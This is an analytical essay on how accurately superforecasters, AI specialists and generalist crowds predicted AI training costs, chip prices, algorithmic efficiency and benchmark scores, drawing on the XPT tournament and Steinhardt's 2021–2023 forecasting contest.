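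The size of the forecasting error also depends on how training cost is calculated. Epoch AI's estimates are about twice as high when it prices the chips at cloud rental rates as when it spreads their purchase cost over their working lives and adds the cost of energy. If the true cost was $300 million, the superforecasters were too low by a factor of almost nine and the experts by a factor of five. If it was $150 million, the factors were about four and two and a half. The experts were closer in both cases, but their advantage was small compared with the error the two groups shared.

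The experts' forecasts started much higher than the superforecasters' and fell after discussion, while the superforecasters' forecasts rose by a smaller amount. The discussion seems to have moved the experts away from the right answer, even though the tournament was meant to reward good arguments. Some of the fall, however, may reflect which experts were still taking part by the end.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI specialist at Open Philanthropy, had published a much higher forecast in 2020. Her report estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, and it assumed a $1 billion training run by 2025. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figures with the superforecasters' forecasts.

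Cotra's forecasts for the first years were too high. Cotra predicted a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing $80 million by the end of 2021, but GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020 and GPT-4 perhaps $50 million in 2022. Cotra thought the largest unreleased models might cost two to eight times as much as published ones, which would close some of the gap. In 2022, after technology shares had fallen, Cotra became less confident of a $1 billion run by 2025, but the original forecast was close if Amodei's figure is roughly right.

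In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, a personal post drafted in early 2023, Hadshar expected both Cotra and the XPT forecasters to be wrong, but the XPT forecasters much more so. Hadshar guessed $650 million for 2025. Hadshar had been working with FRI since November 2022, so any bias would probably have favoured the tournament.

This is the only XPT question about AI investment that has reached its resolution date. Only a later panel forecast AI companies' revenue.

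### Why participants expected spending to stay low

Many forecasters multiplied what they believed the largest experiment cost in 2022 by a modest factor, which keeps a forecast close to the status quo. Hadshar quotes at length from the teams' written summaries, which show why they thought this was reasonable.

Some believed that training costs had "flattened out" at around $10 million. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2017, and PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, had cost roughly the same. An influential OpenAI analysis from 2018 had found that the computing used in the largest training runs was doubling every three to four months. One team calculated that, on this trend, the largest experiment of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. Extended to 2023 or 2024, the trend implied a cost of $200 billion, more than even the biggest companies' total budgets.

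The team was right to reject that trend, but a later analysis with more data had found a doubling time of about six months. At that rate, $10 million in October 2022 would grow to about $200 million by the end of 2024, which is far closer to the later estimates than either group's median was.

Much of the error in the superforecasters' forecast for 2024 came from a starting figure that was too low. If the largest experiment had cost $10 million in 2022, reaching the forecast of $35 million by the end of 2024 would have required growth of almost 80% a year. The forecasts for later years are harder to defend, because the superforecasters also assumed that growth would slow sharply.

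Several teams thought money would become scarce. One wrote that the days of "easy money" might be over, citing cost-cutting at Meta and Google. Another suggested that researchers had been showing off and that companies would soon come to their senses. A commenter on Hadshar's personal post found this baffling, since Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computing. Another replied that the forecasts, made before ChatGPT and Microsoft's much larger later investment, were low but not ridiculous.

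One team also argued that training data was running short. A 2022 paper from Google's DeepMind on its Chinchilla model had suggested that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The team inferred that models with more than about 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) would not have enough data, so developers would build smaller models and use less computing. It expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla. But the cost of training depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model, so a smaller model trained on much more text can cost just as much. The argument therefore works only if developers can't find more text.

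Other participants expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growth in model size. That would follow if developers wanted a fixed amount of computing, but when more computing makes a better product, a lower price can just as well lead them to buy more. Some thought future systems would consist of many separately trained parts, which could keep each experiment small even as total spending rose. Experiments also had a practical time limit, since few people thought it wise to run one for more than several months.

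The participants who expected spending to grow rapidly started with how much developers might be able to pay. They considered the value AI could add, technology companies' budgets, and the share of national income that governments had spent on projects such as the atomic bomb, then asked how quickly spending would rise towards those levels. They also cited competition between rich companies to sell AI and rivalry between the United States and China. One forecaster gave extremely high figures for the more distant future, reasoning that AI might cause explosive economic growth.

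The argument from competition has held up much better than the one about easy money. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Those figures cover the whole company, so they can't be compared directly with the cost of one experiment, but they leave little doubt that spending has risen.

### How the growth rates compound

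Small differences in yearly growth lead to very large differences in cost after a few years. An amount A growing at a yearly rate g reaches A × (1 + g)ⁿ after n years. The table starts from the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for the end of 2024 and applies several growth rates over six years.

| Yearly growth | Source of the rate | Cost at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | Bottom of the superforecasters' implied range | $51 million |
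| 11% | Top of the superforecasters' implied range | $65 million |
| 34% | Bottom of Epoch AI's range | $203 million |
| 91% | Top of Epoch AI's range | $1.7 billion |

Hadshar inferred the growth rates from the XPT forecasts for 2024 and 2050, since nobody in the XPT forecast a rate. The top of the superforecasters' range is the steady annual growth that would lead from their median 95th percentile for 2024 to their median 95th percentile for 2050. At 11% a year, $70 million in 2024 becomes about $1 billion in 2050. The bottom of the range comes from the 5th percentiles in the same way. The experts' implied range was 5.7% to 19.5%.

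Epoch AI based its range on past costs, which its researcher Ben Cottier examined in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*. The range is fairly cautious compared with that history, because Cottier estimated that the cost of a final training run had roughly tripled each year between 2009 and 2022. Epoch AI gave its range an 80% chance of containing the true rate, while Hadshar's ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two are therefore not strictly comparable, but they are so far apart that this difference hardly matters.

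However, this method makes the superforecasters look worse than they were. Their median forecast for 2030 was $100 million, well above the $65 million in the table. Rising from $35 million to $100 million in six years requires growth of 19% a year. They expected spending to grow fairly quickly until 2030 and more slowly after that, so applying a single growth rate up to 2050 understates their forecast for 2030.

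The same thing misled the reader who had been baffled by the forecasts. Using Hadshar's doubling time, this reader calculated that even the superforecasters with the highest forecasts expected a training run to cost only $140 million in 2032. Josh Rosenberg of FRI pointed out that the group's 95th percentile for 2030 was $250 million. The reader apologised but still thought, correctly, that $250 million was much too low. Developers probably spent that much on a single run about six years before 2030.

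These growth rates strongly affect models of when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model estimates how much computing it would take to train such a system and when someone will be able to afford it. The median arrival date is 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, but when Hadshar substituted other forecasts, it moved to 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. In Cotra's similar model, the superforecasters' forecasts gave a median of about 2090, compared with Cotra's own estimates of 2050 in the original report and 2040 in a 2022 update. Spending growth accounted for more of the difference than any other input in both models.

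The superforecasters would probably not have accepted either model. With their inputs, the Direct Approach model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while their own median estimate was below 4%. A reader of Hadshar's personal post argued that the most important and most subjective number in Cotra's model is the amount of computing that transformative AI would require, and that a different but reasonable choice moves the model's median date for transformative AI to about 2030. The spending results remove one reason to expect transformative AI to be far away, but they don't show how close it is.

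### The price of computing

The organisers also asked forecasters to predict the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of one gigaflops on a widely used processor. To compare the answers with other estimates, Hadshar converted them into the number of calculations a dollar buys over a chip's working life. The superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ calculations per dollar, with a range from 3.6 × 10¹⁷ (pessimistic) to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ (optimistic).

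In 2023 Epoch AI put the best available figure at 4.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations per dollar. That was already about six times what the median superforecaster expected a dollar to buy more than a year later, and nearly three times their optimistic figure. Some of this gap could come from the conversion, because assuming that chips last twice as long doubles the number of calculations per dollar.

The main reason for the error was that the question's description linked to an outdated Wikipedia table of computing prices. The table was missing recent chips, including the hardware that the chipmaker Nvidia sells specifically for AI. One team found that five of its eight forecasters had relied on the table, and warned that the team's forecast was therefore faulty. Most of that team's forecasters had ended up predicting that computing would cost more in the future than it already did. The team also thought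 that differences in the source data fully explained why forecasts for 2024 varied so much.

A forecast covering only 26 months depends heavily on its starting figure. Participants who looked at the long-run trend found that a dollar bought about ten times as much computing every decade. At that rate, a dollar would buy only about 65% more by the end of 2024, too little to make up for a several-fold error in the starting figure. Someone who had found the correct price in 2022 and predicted no change would have done better than the median superforecaster.

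Participants mostly debated longer-run influences on price. Those who expected computing to stay expensive cited the slowdown in chip improvement since 2010, physical limits, scarce materials and the danger of a war over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's chips. Those who expected lower prices cited optical and quantum computing. None of these was likely to change the price much by 2024.

Cotra's 2022 estimate for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations per dollar, much closer to Epoch AI's. Cotra allowed for the discounts that make computing two or three times cheaper for large companies, while the XPT question was about the retail price when a chip first goes on sale. Without the discount, Cotra's figure is still about twice the superforecasters'.

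The experts were probably closer than the superforecasters on chip prices too. Hadshar reports that across the three questions the experts' forecasts tended to be nearer to Cotra's by around a factor of ten, and Cotra's figure for chip prices was near Epoch AI's. The factor of ten is only a rough guide, because the two groups' medians for spending in 2024 differed by less than a factor of two. Hadshar gives no separate price forecast for the experts, so it is unclear whether they were too optimistic.

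### Training efficiency on ImageNet

The third question, on algorithms, was how much less computing developers would need to train an image-recognition model as accurate as AlexNet, the model that made deep learning famous in 2012. The answer is a factor, where 10 means that a tenth of the original computing is enough.

The measure came from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI. They rebuilt six leading image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the calculations this took. The best model of 2019 needed about 1/44 as many calculations as AlexNet, which meant the computing required had halved roughly every 16 months.

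The figure of 44 was three years old when the tournament began. One team assumed that efficiency would keep growing 44-fold every seven years. It counted four years of growth, from 2020 to 2024, and multiplied 44 by 8.7 to get 382. But the last entry dated from May 2019, more than five and a half years before the deadline, and counting from then at the same rate gives about 900. Forecasters who agreed on the trend could therefore differ by more than a factor of two just by counting from different dates.

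Most superforecasters seem to have expected a rate close to the old one. From their medians for 2024 and 2030, Hadshar inferred that they expected the computing required to halve every 1.6 years, or about 19 months. Participants who expected slower progress thought that researchers cared more about accuracy than efficiency, that image recognition would soon be good enough, or that such a high growth rate could not last. Some who expected faster progress cited quantum computing, a weak argument because efficiency was measured by the number of calculations required, which a faster machine doesn't reduce.

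A public ranking of image-recognition models provided better evidence of faster progress. One team found several recent models on it that were accurate but used far less computing than the 2019 leader. If those savings carried over to training, researchers had already exceeded the factor of 44, but nobody had recorded it. In December 2022, after the tournament had closed, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in image recognition had been halving about every nine months.

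Hadshar expressed the forecasts as orders of magnitude (factors of ten) gained per year. The superforecasters' implied range was 0.09 to 0.2 and the experts' was 0.15 to 0.23, while Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate was 0.4. Measured against that estimate, both groups underestimated progress, the experts by slightly less. The range for Epoch AI's model is uncertain because Hadshar's post gives it as 0.35 to 0.75 in one place and 0.21 to 0.65 in others. The experts' range overlaps with the second version but not the first.

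Scoring the question against the original list could lead to the opposite conclusion. OpenAI had invited people to submit more efficient models through a web page, but one team noticed that nobody had. If the list never changed, the recorded answer for 2024 would still be 44, and a forecaster who assumed that nobody would work on the problem again would be scored as exactly right.

For example, if one forecaster predicted a factor of 150 and another predicted 400, the first was closer to the recorded value of 44. But if efficiency improved by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year after May 2019, the true factor at the end of 2024 was about 7,500, and the second was closer. Specialists who expected rapid progress could therefore appear to have overestimated it even though their forecasts were too low.

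Questions that depend on a third party's table can also end without an answer. Metaculus marked the result of its 2018 question *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop* as "ambiguous", so the forecasts could not be scored.

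## The tie between the groups over all 38 questions

The AI specialists assigned higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the benchmark results of 2024 and 2025, and experts forecast training costs somewhat more accurately. But across all 38 XPT questions with known answers, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate, according to scores the Forecasting Research Institute published in September 2025. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. The institute called this "overall performance parity" when it announced the full report.

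A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. If participants' scores follow a bell curve, a person 0.18 standard deviations better than the median participant is at about the 57th percentile. The institute also had forecasts from a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, which would be about the 3rd percentile.

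The public did worse than the tied groups, so the tie can't be explained by the answers being mostly luck or so easy that anyone could get them right. But the gap reflects more than skill. XPT participants had spent months discussing the questions and could earn money for accuracy. People who rarely think about small probabilities also tend to overstate them, and someone who gives 10% to each of several disasters that never happen will score much worse than someone who gives 1%, whatever either of them knows about AI.

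### How a standardised score works

The 38 questions had answers in different units, such as dollars per kilogram of hydrogen and points on a benchmark, so the forecasting errors can't simply be averaged. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't give the formula it used, but the usual solution is to divide by a standard deviation. For example, the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where people forecast research results, scales each prediction by a baseline standard deviation and then averages the errors.

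Suppose a forecaster misses a benchmark score by 15 points on a question where the standard deviation is 10 points, and misses a price by $1 on a question where the standard deviation is $2. Dividing each error by the standard deviation gives scaled errors of 1.5 and 0.5, which average 1.0. If participants' average scaled errors have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, this forecaster is half a standard deviation better than the mean.

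This kind of scaling can give a question on which forecasters nearly agreed as much weight as one on which they differed enormously. For example, forecasts of whether a nuclear weapon will kill many people by a certain date might have a standard deviation of one percentage point. If it doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 0.5% beats one who said 1.5% by a full standard deviation. That is enough to cancel a 10-point advantage on an AI benchmark where forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 points.

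With plain Brier scores, the two forecasters would differ by only 0.0002 on the nuclear question, while the specialists beat the superforecasters by about 0.12 on the Olympiad question. Offsetting that one result would take about 600 nuclear questions. The weight of the AI questions in the total therefore depends heavily on the scoring formula.

The choice probably favours the superforecasters if the institute scaled errors by the spread of forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that specialists were generally more pessimistic than superforecasters about threats to humanity. Where specialists were also more pessimistic on the near-term questions, the superforecasters would have scored slightly better on each disaster that did not happen.

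### How close the tie is

A difference that isn't significant is one that chance could easily produce. It doesn't show that the groups are equally good. For groups of 89 and 80 people, like XPT's, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is

√(1/89 + 1/80) ≈ 0.15 standard deviations

if everyone received a score. A measured gap of 0.18 is then compatible with a true gap anywhere from about 0.5 in favour of the group that came out ahead to 0.1 in favour of the other. The real uncertainty is larger, because 38 questions are a small sample of what the organisers might have asked, and many participants made the same mistakes on them. XPT therefore gives good evidence against a very large overall advantage for either group, but a moderate one could have gone unnoticed.

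### Where the specialists' lead on AI went

Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI. The rest were about biological weapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Four of the AI questions covered the three benchmarks and the Olympiad, and adding those on training costs, chip prices and efficiency would make seven. The institute mentions "other AI progress indicators" in its summary but doesn't give a total.

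With so few AI questions, even a substantial lead on them nearly vanishes in the average. If specialists were half a standard deviation better on four questions and no better on the other 34, their overall lead would be

0.5 × 4/38 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations

which XPT had no chance of detecting. A lead of a full standard deviation on seven questions would come to 0.18, as large as the whole gap between the best and worst groups.

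The institute compared superforecasters with experts forecasting within their own field, so the experts were AI specialists on MATH and climate specialists on hydrogen. Superforecasters were more accurate than the climate specialists on two green technologies, which offset some of the AI specialists' lead. The tie therefore doesn't show that AI specialists and superforecasters are equally good at forecasting AI.

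Averaging can hide differences within AI too. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, in which the forecasts showed no general bias towards fast or slow progress when all the questions were pooled. But forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing, in counts of publications and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. The errors in opposite directions had cancelled. (The analyst warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked these results.)

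Anyone who divides the 38 questions by subject and picks the subject with the largest gap will find an apparently better group, even if the differences are pure chance. The AI gap is less suspicious than most such findings because AI was one of the tournament's main subjects from the start and the specialists led on all four capability questions. But the gap still rests on a handful of results.

### Why the mechanical forecasts did so well

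Individual participants failed to beat either the no-change forecast or trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the mix of questions. Many were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-changing quantities, whose trends continued.

A forecaster can lose to the no-change forecast on unlikely events without having forecast badly. Suppose there are 20 unrelated disasters, each with a true chance of 1%. There is about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that none of them happens, in which case a rule that gives every disaster 0% gets a perfect score and beats a forecaster who correctly gave each one 1%. The forecaster wins in the long run, but the expected Brier scores are 0.0099 and 0.01, and no tournament has enough questions to reveal such a small difference.

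Slow-moving quantities cause a similar problem. A forecaster who reads about a new subsidy and predicts faster growth in solar power may have a good reason, but the forecast will be less accurate than trend extrapolation if the old trend continues. Trend extrapolation misses turning points, but it looks very accurate in a period with few of them.

These results don't support predicting that AI won't improve. On MATH, predicting no change from Minerva's score would have missed by about 45 points, three times the specialists' error. The institute's summary doesn't score the baselines separately on AI, but the no-change baseline evidently did well overall because of the questions on other subjects.

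Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of individuals to about the 84th. This improvement was more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. A government office or company that wants forecasts on a mixture of subjects therefore seems to gain much more from taking the median of several people's forecasts than from choosing between superforecasters and experts.

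Even so, the institute found only weak evidence that the medians were better than a forecast of no change, and no evidence that they were better than trend extrapolation. The forecasters had been chosen for their knowledge or their record, and had spent four months in discussion.

Two groups whose members are equally accurate on average can have medians that differ greatly in accuracy. Suppose the right answer is 60, and the five members of one group say 45, 45, 60, 75 and 75, while all five members of another say 48. Members miss by 12 points on average in both groups, but the first group's median is exactly right and the second's is 12 points too low. If superforecasters think more alike than experts do, or the reverse, individuals in the two groups could be equally accurate even though one group's median is clearly better.

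### How much four AI questions prove

Suppose someone starts out thinking that the specialists' and the superforecasters' views of AI progress are equally likely to be right. Each result is then evidence for the view of whichever group gave it the higher probability, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong that evidence is.

| Question | Specialists' probability divided by superforecasters' |
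|---|---|
| MATH | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, the ratios could be multiplied:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The odds would be 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists' picture, a probability of more than 98%. Even someone who started at 4 to 1 against the specialists would finish at 16 to 1 in their favour.

But the four results were clearly not independent, because they all depended on language models improving faster than people expected. If someone had told the superforecasters in 2022 that AI would score almost 95% on MATH by the end of 2024, they would surely have raised their forecasts for the other three questions too. They had more room to raise them than the specialists did, so the two groups' revised forecasts might have been close. In that case, after MATH had surprised everyone, the later results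 would have added little evidence about which group was more accurate.

If a single surprise drove all four results, together they are about as strong as one typical ratio, roughly 3 to 1, in the specialists' favour. Someone who began undecided would now give the specialists' picture about a 75% chance. The person who began 4 to 1 against the specialists would still lean slightly towards the superforecasters.

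The right ratio is probably between 3 to 1 and 65 to 1. One could arguably count two separate surprises, one in mathematical reasoning (MATH and the Olympiad) and one in knowledge and reading (MMLU and QuALITY), which would give about 8 to 1. There is no precise way to count surprises, but treating four related benchmarks as independent tests greatly exaggerates the evidence.

The multiplication has another flaw. It uses group probabilities, and no single superforecaster may have given exactly 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to the four outcomes. Suppose half of a group gives each of four outcomes a 40% chance and the other half gives each 2%. The group's average for each outcome is 21%, and multiplying the four averages gives about 0.2%. But if each member treats the outcomes as independent, the members' probabilities that all four will happen average about 1.3%, more than six times as much.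 Multiplying averages lowers the result for a group whose members disagree, so the figure of 65 could be too high or too low, depending on which group was more divided.

The institute also chose these four questions to illustrate how surprising AI progress had been. A full calculation would include every AI question with an answer. The results on training costs suggest it would still favour the experts, but very few AI specialists answered those questions. Four questions about one technology would also fall well short of the Social Science Prediction Platform's minimum for ranking forecasters on its standardised error, which is 10 numerical forecasts across five studies.

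### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

If the most accurate participants had mostly been worried about catastrophe and extinction, or mostly unworried, outsiders would have had a reason to trust that side more.

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' median estimates of various risks by 2100. It found no consistent pattern, and the correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, with none significant. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are more credible.

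The correlations between accuracy and worry about AI used accuracy on all 38 questions, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen has little to do with whether someone is right about AI. So they don't necessarily conflict with the benchmark results, in which AI specialists were more accurate than superforecasters as well as more worried. Comparing beliefs about AI risk with accuracy on the AI questions alone would be more relevant, but very noisy because there are so few of those questions.

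Noise also affects the correlations over all 38 questions. The more people's scores depend on luck, the closer to zero any correlation with those scores will be. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15. With 169 people, that is roughly the smallest correlation that counts as significant, so the result would fall short of significance about half the time. A modest relationship between skill and beliefs about risk could therefore exist without showing up in XPT.

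Asking more short-range questions might not help much, since people with opposite views on extinction answered the existing ones similarly. Even if one side had been more accurate, its skill might not extend to 2100. *Is it so much to ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about forecasts of existential risk, cites a literature review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on long-range forecasters. The post's author usually just believes the combined forecasts on sites such as Metaculus, but finds none of those for existential risk reliable.

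Someone who gave equal weight to the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would start with an estimate of about 1.7% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. If being right about benchmarks carried over completely to being right about extinction, odds of 3 to 1 in the specialists' favour would raise the estimate to about 2.3%, and odds of 65 to 1 would raise it to almost 3%. So even the reading of the four results most favourable to the specialists doesn't quite double the estimate, and there is little reason to think the skill carries over completely. The scores are a reason to expect faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, but they don't show how dangerous that progress will be.

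The next large set of XPT questions has answers due in 2030. The institute plans to use them to test whether people who are accurate five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-run risk. That will be a better test than the 2024 questions because it covers a longer period and the groups disagreed more about some of the AI outcomes. Other 2030 questions can't show which group was more accurate because their forecasts were so similar. Both groups, for example, expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by then.

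## Steinhardt's benchmark forecasting contest, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, ten months before the XPT began, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest in which generalists competed for money to forecast AI's scores on MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks. The generalists greatly underestimated progress on MATH by 2022, and Steinhardt had apparently expected even less progress. A year later, Steinhardt registered numerical forecasts that were more accurate than the generalists'. Few other AI specialists took part, so the contest shows more about how hard the scores were to predict than about which group predicts them better.

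### The questions and the forecasters

Steinhardt's research group commissioned six forecasting questions, according to *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (Steinhardt, 2021). Two were about how much computing different countries and organisations would use. The other four were each about the best score on one benchmark on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, Something Something v2 and a version of the image benchmark CIFAR-10. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognise what happens in a video. The CIFAR-10 version measures how robust a model is to small changes in the pictures that are designed to fool it.

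The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. They were generalists, some with good records, but they were not the superforecasters the Good Judgment Project had selected. Later accounts often call them superforecasters anyway, as Planned Obsolescence does and as Steinhardt does in one place.

Forecasters had until the end of September 2021 to enter, and the pay was low. Each of the six questions had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) estimates that with 60 to 70 participants, the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each year forecast. Forecasts for 2022, the nearest deadline, paid even less because only $3,000 of the contest's $30,000 was for that year. With 65 participants, that is about $8 per person for each question.

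### The results for June 2022

| Benchmark | Hypermind's forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, so the forecasters expected a gain of about 6 points and the actual gain was 43. Planned Obsolescence reports that they thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Suppose that meant a 5% chance, which is generous. If their forecast was a bell curve centred on 12.7%, its standard deviation was

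(20 − 12.7) / 1.645 ≈ 4.4 points

because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. The result was then about 8.5 standard deviations too high, which should practically never happen. The forecasters had allowed for faster or slower improvement of the kind they had already seen, and left almost no room for a new approach that worked.

The forecasters missed by less on MMLU, but the score was still outside their 90% range. How much progress they had expected depends on the starting score. Planned Obsolescence uses GPT-3's 44%, while *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) lists a score of 48.9% for the model UnifiedQA in October 2020. From the higher starting score, the forecasters expected a gain of about 8 points, and the actual gain was almost 19.

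The other two results were inside the 90% ranges, though near the edges. If the four benchmarks were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would miss two or more of them only about 5% of the time. But both misses involved language models, so they were probably related. The size of the MATH error is therefore better evidence of overconfidence than the number of misses.

The MATH result also depended on timing. Google released Minerva's score on the day the question closed, which Steinhardt was told was a coincidence. If Google had released it a day later, the forecasts would have been almost 6 points too high, and the first conclusion drawn from the contest might have been that people expected too much of AI.

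The forecasts for later years don't have this problem. The table shows the MATH scores that the Hypermind forecasters expected when they were asked in 2021. The last score comes from Barnett's Metaculus question, and AI had reached it by the end of 2024. The best score to date can't fall, so the scores for 2024 and 2025 are minimums.

| 30 June | Forecast made in 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
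| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% |
| 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

The forecasters' range for 2025 was roughly 40% to 60%, and the score ended up at least 34 points above that range. AI had almost reached their 2025 forecast by the first deadline, three years earlier.

### Slower progress on robustness

On the altered CIFAR-10 pictures, the best score was almost 4 points below the forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI was quickly becoming more capable but only slowly becoming safer.

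One result on one image benchmark in one year, inside the forecasters' 90% range, is weak evidence for that conclusion. It does show that they weren't pessimistic about all AI progress. Steinhardt's review of the second year covers only MATH and MMLU, the two benchmarks where progress had been most surprising, so we can't tell from it whether forecasters overestimated robustness again.

### Whether better forecasters would have seen it coming

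Steinhardt considered three ways the contest itself might have caused the errors. The pay may have been too low for people to try hard, Hypermind's forecasters may not have been skilled enough, or the website may have distorted their answers. On some questions the site limited how wide a forecast could be, so people who were very unsure couldn't express their full uncertainty.

The forecaster Eli Lifland, who had published forecasts for the contest, complained about these limits. But Lifland's forecast for the 2022 MATH question hadn't reached the limit, and the result was even further outside it than outside the crowd's forecast. In a comment on Steinhardt's review, Lifland gave a 90% chance that the MATH result of 50.3% would have been above the 95th percentile of a forecast made with a more flexible tool. The limits may have mattered more on MMLU, where Lifland gave a 40% chance that the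 result would have been inside the 90% range without them.

Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Its members had better pay and more interest in AI than Hypermind's forecasters, and they used a tool without Hypermind's limits, but they also underestimated progress. The 50.3% that Minerva scored in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had given only about a 25% chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher.

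One reader of the review, who acknowledged the benefit of hindsight, argued that forecasters should at least have been less certain. Researchers had tried only a couple of models on MATH, and scores on new benchmarks sometimes jump. On LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH. Mathematics scores may be especially likely to jump, because a model that learns to do arithmetic and basic algebra reliably can suddenly solve many kinds of problem.

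This seems right to me as a criticism of the ranges.

LAMBADA is a single example picked after the event, so it can't show how common such jumps are. But a forecaster who knew of it could have assigned a 5% or 10% chance to a large jump on MATH without knowing that Google was working on Minerva.

### What specialists expected in 2021

Steinhardt made no numerical forecast in the first round but commented on the crowd's forecasts in August 2021. Steinhardt was surprised that the crowd predicted more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and doubted that a personal forecast range for that year would have included 50%. The idea of AI reaching 80% by 2028 seemed "wild" to Steinhardt. On this evidence, the generalist forecasters were more accurate than Steinhardt, the specialist who had hired them.

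Steinhardt guessed that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse, since most colleagues seemed to expect slower progress. As evidence, Steinhardt recalled that when the group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. No other researcher's forecast from that time is on record, so the comparison for 2021 relies on Steinhardt's remarks and impression of other researchers.

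### The second round

After the first results, Steinhardt urged machine-learning researchers to register forecasts for the following year. He registered his own in July 2022, after a one-hour exercise with his research group. Metaculus had opened a matching question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), on 4 July, and it eventually drew 60 forecasters. Hypermind took new forecasts until 14 August. Steinhardt and the forecasters on both platforms could therefore have known about Minerva.

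The table gives the median forecasts for 30 June 2023 as they stood in mid-July 2022.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in June 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| Best score in June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, according to *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023). Both are near the middle, where most results should fall if a forecaster is well calibrated. Steinhardt judged Metaculus's forecasts slightly better than his own because they had expected somewhat faster progress, and his larger error was underestimating the MMLU result.

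Hypermind came last because of MMLU, where the result was again far outside its forecast range. Steinhardt had said beforehand that this forecast was too low. Minerva was much better than Chinchilla, which held the MMLU record, on the science and mathematics subjects that make up a third of the benchmark. A model that matched the better of the two on every subject would have scored about 74.2%, already above Hypermind's median forecast for a year later. But Steinhardt thought Hypermind's MATH forecast was better than Metaculus's or his own, because its range was narrower and still contained the result.

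The ranking therefore depends heavily on GPT-4's result on one benchmark, MMLU. In October 2022 Google's Flan-PaLM scored 75.2% on MMLU, which was closer to Hypermind's median than to Steinhardt's. GPT-4 later scored 11 points higher, which was the record in June 2023. A version of GPT-4 also set the MATH record, so the two results are hardly independent.

### How Steinhardt reached the forecasts

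The best score on MATH had risen by about 2.9 points a month, which would have taken it to 85% by June 2023. But scores on other benchmarks had usually risen more slowly after a big jump, so Steinhardt assumed 60% of that rate, which gave 71%. Steinhardt also reached 71% by adding up the gains from improvements that researchers could still make to Minerva, such as training it on more mathematics or choosing better among its answers.

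Steinhardt then raised the median to 73% because Metaculus was at 74%. His original 71% would have missed by 1.4 points instead of 3.4. More importantly, his final forecast was based partly on the crowd's, so comparing the two reveals little about the value of expertise.

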